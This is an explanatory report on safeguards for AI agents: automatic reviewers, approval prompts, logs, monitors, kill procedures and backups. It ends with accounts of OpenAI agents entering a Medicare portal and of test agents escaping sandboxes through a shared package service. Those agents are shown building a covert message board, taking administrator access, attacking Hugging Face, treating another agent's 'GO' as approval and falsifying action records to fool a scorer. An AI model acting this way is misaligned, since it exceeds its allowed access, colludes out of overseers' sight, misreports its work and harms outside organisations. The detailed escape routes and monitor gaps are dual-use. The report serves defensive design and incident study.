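A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts without requiring users to pay more attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because Claude could work freely inside the boundary and needed approval only to go outside it. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect users of Claude Cowork, which is meant for office work, to judge shell commands at all. It recommends that administrators set fixed limits for such users instead.

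### How an automatic reviewer works

An automatic reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

Anthropic describes how Claude Code's reviewer handles an action:

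1. Ordinary rules allow actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project. These never reach the reviewer.
2. For everything else, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer looks at the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

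The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results the tools return. Claude therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But the reviewer also can't always trace where Claude got a detail. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

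Codex's reviewer sees more, including tool results and the messages Codex shows the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up. This helps it understand the request, but gives hidden instructions a way to reach it. It reviews only actions that need approval, mostly because they would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

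One reason to use a separate model is that agents don't reliably act on what they know. When *SEAM* (2026) asked models about the pages the agent had seen, those that could reason before responding answered that the agent should stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks. Asking the agent itself just before it confirmed an action reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. By then, the agent often failed to use a fact it had read several screens earlier.

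### Published error rates

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Claude Code's quick check alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%.

Most published error rates come from the companies that sell the reviewers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the first independent test of Claude Code's reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested that reviewer with invented attacks in a pilot with Anthropic.

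| Reviewer | Who measured it | Harmful cases | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | Not given |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research | Invented attacks, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 7% | Not given |
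| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues | Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those it saw | 31.9% of those it saw |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI | Invented cases of going beyond the instructions | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of real requests |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | As above |

We can't rank the two products by these figures, because the cases differ. Anthropic's 17% is also based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

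Ji and colleagues chose tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target or the risk was not, so their rates don't describe ordinary work. But they did find that the reviewer never saw edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. Version control usually makes such edits reversible, but that's little help if saving a file immediately changes a live system.

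Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer helped. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with its reviewer on. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

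Neither company claims that its reviewer is enough by itself. OpenAI's testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An agent that asks 200 times a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, 250 days a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 50 harmful requests a year, or one every five working days. Suppose also that 10 of the 200 daily requests, and half of the harmful ones, are for irreversible actions.

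If a person answers every request and catches harmful ones at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the average is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

A person who answers only 10 well-designed requests should do better. The example assumes they catch half, which is between the 17% in Anthropic's experiment and the 76% for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. The automatic reviewer catches 83%.

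| Arrangement | Questions for a person each day | Irreversible harms let through, of 25 a year | Reversible harms let through, of 25 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers everything | 200 | 23 | 23 |
| A person answers only irreversible requests | 10 | 12 or 13 | 25 |
| The reviewer checks everything | None routinely | About 4 | About 4 |
| The reviewer checks everything, and a person also answers irreversible requests | About 10 | About 2 | About 4 |

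Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions, rather than every action, roughly halves the irreversible harm and lets through just two more reversible harms a year. At 33 seconds a decision, it also takes under six minutes a day instead of almost two hours. But if the 10 daily requests are so uninformative that the person still catches only 17% of the harmful ones, about 21 irreversible harms get through, which is hardly better than asking about everything.

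The reviewer would also block around 200 harmless actions a year. About five of every six blocks would be mistaken, so staff may start to ignore blocks as well.

The last row assumes that the person and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. If the person's catch rate fell by the same proportion here, three or four irreversible harms would get through instead of two. The person matters more when the reviewer is weak. If the reviewer missed 70.3% of harmful actions, as in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, it would let through about 18 irreversible harms, and a person who caught half would prevent nine.

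### Whether approval makes someone responsible

These error rates don't settle whether a person should approve an action, because there are also legal and moral reasons to require it. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Someone who refuses a loan can be asked why and held accountable, but a model can't be punished or sued. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right could apply when an agent refuses a loan, but not when it deletes a test server.

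The opposing argument is that approval often shifts blame to the approver without improving safety. The person who answers 200 requests a day in the example would let through 46 harmful ones a year and would be on record as having approved each one. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also warns that constant approval can produce superficial consent.

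The objection is convincing when the person approving actions has too little time or information to refuse, or would get into trouble for refusing. It is much weaker when they see a few clear requests and can say no. The legal and moral argument requires somebody to answer for the action, but not necessarily the person who clicked "approve". An organisation can hold the manager who set the agent's permissions and approval rules responsible, since that manager can also reduce the number of approval requests.

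An organisation can test whether its approvals work by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. Every few weeks, it can replace the text of one approval request with that of a dangerous action, without running anything dangerous, and record whether the person refuses. If most people approve the fake requests, the organisation should change the prompts or ask for approval less often before it blames anyone for approving a real one.

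## Monitoring, stopping the agent and recovering

Some harmful actions will get past every check meant to prevent them. The organisation then has to notice what happened, stop the agent and repair the damage. It can't do any of this well without a reliable record of the agent's actions.

### What to record

Someone who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct each action from the record. The table shows what the online shop would record when its agent changes one customer's address.

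| What to record | Example | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The address agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | To find other actions by the same agent or version |
| Instruction | The customer's email and the agent's standing instructions | To check whether anyone asked for the change |
| Tool call | Change the address of customer 20815, with the old and new values and the time | To undo exactly this change |
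| Result | The database accepted the change | To know whether it took effect |
| Change of privilege | A manager allowed unattended changes on 3 March | To find out why the agent was able to act |

Logs should include whatever each tool returned. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the call that opened the page looks harmless, and staff can find the cause only in the page's text. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance therefore recommends recording what information the agent retrieved as well as which tools it used. It also recommends regular audits of identities and privileges, which can reveal that an agent has gradually gained unintended access.

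At 20 kilobytes per action, a million actions a day would add 20 gigabytes to such logs. An organisation can afford to store that much, but people can't read it all, so software has to be able to search each field. The logs also collect any passwords that tools return. The harness should remove the ones it recognises, and only a few people should be able to read the logs, because other passwords may remain in them.

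The agent must not be able to change the log. In the guidance's scenario of an agent that installs security patches, a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent might also delete logs without any attacker, for instance to free space on a full disk so that it can finish a task.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the harness is a natural place to record the agent's actions because they pass through it. The harness should immediately send each entry to a separate machine that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The guidance adds that a person should approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

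A harness's log can still be incomplete. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the harness may record one tool call while the script sends 1,000 commands to a database. The database's own log will contain all 1,000. Comparing the two logs can also reveal that someone else is using the agent's credential. When attackers claim to have stolen a file, Eurasia Review recommends checking the records of the organisation that holds it. Staff should likewise check an agent's summary of its own work against the logs of the systems it used.

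### Events, sequences and reasoning

An organisation can monitor single events on its systems, sequences of an agent's actions, or the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

| What staff monitor | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System events | A deleted backup, a new administrator account, a refused login | Misuse of a valid credential, when each event looks routine |
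| Sequences of actions | A search for passwords followed by a login, or an upload after the agent has read private data | A single destructive command, or harm spread over many sessions |
| Chain of thought | A plan to go beyond the scope, before the agent acts on it | Harm that the reasoning leaves out or explains away |

Monitoring events takes few resources and doesn't depend on anything the agent writes. But many harmful events look like ordinary work. Microsoft describes a compromised package that runs inside an AI system and requests cloud credentials 86 seconds later. AI systems often request such credentials for legitimate reasons, so the request looks routine in the log.

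A sequence of requests provides more context than a single request. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* summarises a Microsoft report on an attack tool built from AI agents. Microsoft advises defenders to look for bursts of varied, unusual requests from one source, which are a more reliable sign than any fixed piece of text because the agents keep varying their attempts. However, a company's own agents also send bursts of varied requests during normal work. An alert for anyone who opens 50 files in an hour may work for employees but go off constantly for a coding agent.

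The monitor also needs to see a long enough sequence of actions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant exposed live passwords in 10 sessions after it failed to find a configuration file and read all the settings on the computer instead. The finding comes from a security vendor, but it illustrates a real gap, because a monitor that starts afresh with each session can't connect the tenth exposure to the first. Subagents create a similar gap when one reads private data and another sends a message. Logging their actions under the same task number lets the monitor treat them as one sequence.

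The chain of thought can show why an agent is doing something, and may reveal a bad plan early enough to prevent it. Some developers use a second model to inspect the reasoning for signs of prompt injection. Developers report that chain-of-thought monitoring has limits, so an organisation shouldn't rely on it alone. It is most useful alongside the action log. The government guidance recommends flagging any difference between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does, such as writing that it is checking a backup and then sending a command to delete it.

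### Why most alarms are false

Take the organisation from the first section, whose 2,000 agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In one day it produces

10 × 90% = 9 true alarms

and

999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take staff about 84 hours a day, a full day's work for more than ten people. They would probably also start to dismiss alarms without reading them, as users do with permission prompts.

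The monitor seems accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. The table compares four ways of changing the monitor.

| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches only 80%, with a tenth of the false alarm rate | 8 | 100 | 7% |
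| Adds a second check that keeps 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 8 or 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Covers only irreversible actions | 4 or 5 | 8 | 36% |

Catching every harmful action barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more, even if the monitor then misses one more harmful action a day. A second check also helps, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

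The last row is based on Anthropic's finding that about 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million, and on the assumption that these include half of the ten harmful actions. The organisation gets no immediate warning of the other five, but it can undo them once someone discovers them. This is a good reason to give irreversible actions the fastest human review and check samples of the rest later.

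Staff can also sort the alarms. The guidance recommends prioritizing high-risk cases, including those where a limit blocked the agent or a person refused an action. Grouping alarms by cause also saves time. If one harmless script causes 300 of the day's false alarms, one correction to the monitor removes them all.

### How quickly staff have to respond

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets, which work like passwords for programs. Once the agents had a secret, they could act inside the organisation with that program's privileges.

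Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article, adds detail to the five-minute intrusion described earlier. The agent signed in as the application whose secret it had found and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service that stores passwords and keys. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

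The article also cites an FBI alert on slower intrusions, some of which gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Attackers used the agents in these cases, but an organisation's own agent can do damage just as fast, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an intruder's agent signs in, one minute before the agent starts copying data. Staff take five minutes to answer, ten to investigate and two to cancel the credential. The agent then has 16 minutes to copy data. If the monitor suspended the credential automatically within ten seconds, the agent would copy nothing.

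A monitor that suspended an agent on every alarm would interrupt the organisation's own agents without good reason about 1,000 times a day, or once every two days for each agent. That may be acceptable if a second automatic check can release most of the agents within a minute, but much less so if each has to wait for a person. An organisation can reserve automatic suspension for alarms about irreversible actions and respond to other alarms by removing only the agent's write access. The guidance recommends rules of this kind, which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

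Limiting an agent's speed also gives staff more time to respond. If they take five minutes, an agent deleting ten files a second will delete 3,000 files before they respond. With a limit of 20 files a minute, it will delete at most 100.

Eurasia Review argues that responding faster is a poor substitute for refusing the request. In its example, a software supplier's account is allowed to read thousands of one customer's engineering drawings. One night, the account requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. A monitor that counts files probably won't flag one more, but a file service that enforces the limits of the supplier's contract can refuse the request, whether the cause was a mistake, a stolen credential or an AI agent.

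### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

The person who notices a problem often doesn't own the agent. Users should be able to stop their own sessions, and staff on duty should be able to stop any agent at any hour without first proving that it has done harm. Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the damage, while a mistaken stop usually loses only some unfinished work. If a supplier hosts the agent, the organisation also needs to know whom to call there at night.

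Operators must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. A message telling it to stop is only text for the model to read. The agent may not read it until a long command finishes, or may be following an attacker's instructions instead. The government guidance also warns that a model may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The stop controls therefore have to be outside the agent, in the machine that runs it, the network gateway and the services that accept its credentials.

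None of these controls is enough by itself. Ending the agent's program doesn't cancel a credential it has copied elsewhere, and cancelling the credential doesn't stop a command that a server has already accepted. A full stop takes several steps:

1. Suspend the agent's identity and credentials, so that services refuse its new requests.
2. Cut its network connections and end its program, along with any subagents.
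3. Cancel the jobs it has scheduled, which would otherwise run after it has stopped.
4. Revoke any other credentials it created or could have read.
5. Check the services' own logs to confirm that its requests have ended.
6. Keep the logs and a copy of the agent's machine for the investigation.

Revoking an agent's token doesn't always end its access immediately. Some services check that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, but don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked. A one-hour token may keep working on those services for the rest of its hour. Staff need to know which services work this way so that they can block the agent at the service itself.

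Deleting a leaked credential from a file doesn't revoke it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, planted nine of them in a simulated code repository. According to Help Net Security, an agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated the repository. One was a key that a developer had removed in the very next change but that remained in the project's history. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) explains that cleaning up the history can help, but the essential step is to revoke the credential.

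Staff sometimes hesitate to revoke a credential because they don't know what else depends on it. Gridinsoft's *AI-Assisted Intrusion* recommends that every production credential have an owner and a recovery procedure. Otherwise, an urgent response may depend on finding the one person who remembers how the system works. Gridinsoft also advises staff handing over an incident to list the credentials they've revoked and any routes still open, because blocking one harmful change doesn't end an intrusion.

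An abrupt stop can cause damage too. If an agent is stopped halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. The usual remedy is to group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Where work has to continue, a person or a simple script should be ready to take over, and the organisation should rehearse the handover.

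### Restoring what the agent changed

With delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time. Staff can then reverse a mistake, as long as the agent can't shorten the delay or permanently delete the data itself. The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice. A seven-day delay won't save a file that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, unless the service notifies the file's owner straight away. Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites, so the service also needs to keep a version history. Delayed deletion can also conflict with a customer's right to have data erased, so the organisation needs a way to delete such data permanently with a person's approval.

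Backups should be in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach. Having the backup system collect copies from the database is safer than having the agent's server send them, because the server then needs no access to the backups. The less often the system makes copies, the more data the organisation can lose. An online shop that takes 300 orders an hour could lose up to 7,200 orders with a daily backup, but no more than 300 with an hourly one.

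Restoring a whole backup can do more harm than the original mistake. Suppose the shop's agent corrupts 40 addresses at 10 a.m. and staff notice at 6 p.m. Restoring the 2 a.m. backup would repair the addresses but erase 4,800 orders placed since then. If the log contains the old addresses, a script can restore just those 40, after checking that none of those customers has moved since.

The shop should also practise restoring a full backup and time it, so that it knows before an emergency how long it would have to close. Restoring 2,000 gigabytes at 200 gigabytes an hour would keep it closed for ten hours.

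The agent may need restoring too. Microsoft warns that someone can alter the memory an agent keeps between tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the source of that premise is gone. If the shop repairs its database but restarts the agent with the same memory, the agent may make the same changes again. Rolling back the agent therefore has to include restoring its memory from before the incident.

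It can help to delay actions that nobody can undo. For example, a shop can hold outgoing emails for 30 minutes so that staff have time to cancel a false notice. After a disclosure, it can change any exposed passwords. The people and organisations affected may also be able to protect themselves, but only if someone tells them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was asked to research medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, through a flaw that let it run commands on the server without logging in.

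Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table gives that article's dates, in Australian time, except for two. The date of the referral to the Australian Signals Directorate comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the last date comes from the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

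| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and inform the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
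| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Some reports date the intrusion to 18 June because it happened early in the morning in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Accounts also differ on when OpenAI found out. The company has said it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. The tabled documents show that OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, though it may have discovered it shortly before recording it.

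Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken three months to inform his government. The 83 days between the intrusion and the email include two separate failures. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. OpenAI could find the June intrusion only because it still had the records. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost them.

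According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". It found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The agent had seen unpublished statistics and the names of internal files, and created a small test file on the server. The harm seems to have been limited, but the flaw was still there when the agency tested for it in September. An earlier warning would have let staff fix it sooner, leaving less time for someone malicious to find it.

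The way OpenAI sent the warning caused further delay. It emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they took almost 36 hours to find the message. The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", although it also said that a model had already used the flaw. A weekend passed before staff started checking whether the flaw was real. A phone call to Services Australia's security centre, which operates day and night, might have produced a response within hours.

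OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It also admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

A company can't warn outsiders about every alarm when fewer than one in 100 is real. It can first read the agent's transcript and check whether the agent reached a real system, which should take hours rather than weeks. If it did, the company should send a notice, even an incomplete one, with the time of the access, what the agent did, whether the agent has stopped, and the name of someone to call. If nobody acknowledges the notice that day, the company should telephone the organisation or go through the national cybersecurity agency. Organisations can help by sending any report of actual access straight to the security staff on duty, including at weekends.

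## A case in which several safeguards failed: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was more serious than the Medicare intrusion, which came to light in the review that followed. Agents at OpenAI had been finding ways onto the internet since May, and staff had noticed parts of this activity three times before the break-in.

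The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in separate containers without a direct internet connection. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally and that could fetch packages from outside. Many agents shared one credential for it. OpenAI had also switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

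About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint review with Redwood Research. Both organisations are AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### May: the first ways out

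On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make the package service fetch them, but failed. Four days later, an agent on a similar task left a note in the service asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages through the service. By 26 May, agents had made the service connect to the internet for them.

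The sandboxes should have prevented this. They blocked direct connections, but they all relied on one service that stored what agents wrote and had its own connection to the internet. Removing that connection would have closed the route out, and giving each agent its own copy of the service would have prevented the message board.

Some training tasks also allowed agents to browse through a web cache, which should have let them read pages but not send anything. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, agents on these tasks found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to publish material on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events are connected.

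Around the same date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. This warning should have reached the security leaders, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. OpenAI would probably have closed the route in May if it had had a rule to stop any run that accessed the internet without authorisation and report it to the security team.

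### 27 June: the alert

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in the package service to gain administrator access. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

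The monitor had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the source. The technical report gives no reason for the decision to continue. Scanning a network may have looked normal for a hacking test, although this network was not the agents' target.

Stopping the run by default until someone could explain the activity would have been enough, and pausing a test for a day does little harm. If responders had then looked through the service's user accounts, they could have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before.

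### 4 to 7 July: the outage and the restart

The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. Their heavy use of the package service made it fail late on 4 July, and the next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service without the shared credential. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

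Before restarting the tests, OpenAI should have asked why agents had attacked the service at all. But the leaders of the response didn't know how important the message board was, although colleagues had seen it in late May and on 27 June. So they fixed the flaw the agents had used and left the service with a route to the internet. OpenAI should have kept the tests off until it had removed that route and had a live monitor watching the agents.

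Rebuilding the service also did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

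### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their containers. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent got past them through the package service. The network controls were a second layer of defence, but they had the same gap as the first.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that allowed changes to the platform, and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on them. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one program to administrator access in several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process datasets), took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application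 that a customer ran at the cloud company Modal, and used it to launch parts of the attack.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. A monitor able to end a run could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning would have been useful evidence, because many of them wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company without permission.

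Hugging Face's own safeguards failed too. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days and began with two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let outsiders run code. Processing uploaded datasets in a sandbox that held no production credentials would have limited the damage from both.

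Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test, and found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. This is consistent with OpenAI's longer list of damage, which includes Hugging Face's own code and credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, calls the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

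### 16 to 20 July: OpenAI recognises its part

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had affected its data. Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package service. If the two companies had compared their records on 17 July, they might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents three days earlier than they did.

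Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's identities. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They then took over a host through a recently published Linux flaw that OpenAI had not patched on that machine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

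Patching the host would have blocked that route. Automatically suspending the flagged identities at 12:03 might also have cut off the agents before they read the secrets.

A separate group of agents, running another unreleased model, found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. Keys left behind by intruders are a familiar problem in computer security, but here they let agents that had taken no part in the original attack continue it.

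On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The same day, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role, which it disclosed publicly on 21 July.

### Why the agents kept going

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. This set makes up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from it. An unsolved task was therefore about

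(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. Some of these tasks may simply be very hard, but METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

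Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the flags they already had would have passed.

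If METR and Redwood are right, protecting the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack. Letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty might have helped more.

Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their scope. One paused because it thought its next step would cause unauthorised harm, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. It treated this as permission, although the other agent had no authority to approve the step. An approval system should therefore accept decisions only through a channel that agents can't write to. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

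Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, mainly to fool the scorer. METR and Redwood found altered tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and the alterations were all apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements can be true only if those logs were separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

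### The limits of METR and Redwood's commission

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the review. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review's remit covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. The review therefore can't confirm why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or whether OpenAI's changes will work.

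OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgements during drafting.

The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. The findings about what the agents in the attack did are probably more reliable than those about why they did it, because the reviewers could check samples of the actions against the message board.

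METR and Redwood carried out a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

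### What OpenAI changed

The table compares the main weaknesses with the changes OpenAI described in August, some of which it was still introducing.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The package service gave sandboxes a route outside | High-risk work gets no internet access, either directly or through another service, and two separate layers of controls enforce this |
| Agents took over the machines around their containers | High-risk code runs in isolated virtual machines, hosts have more sensors, and OpenAI's own models regularly look for weaknesses |
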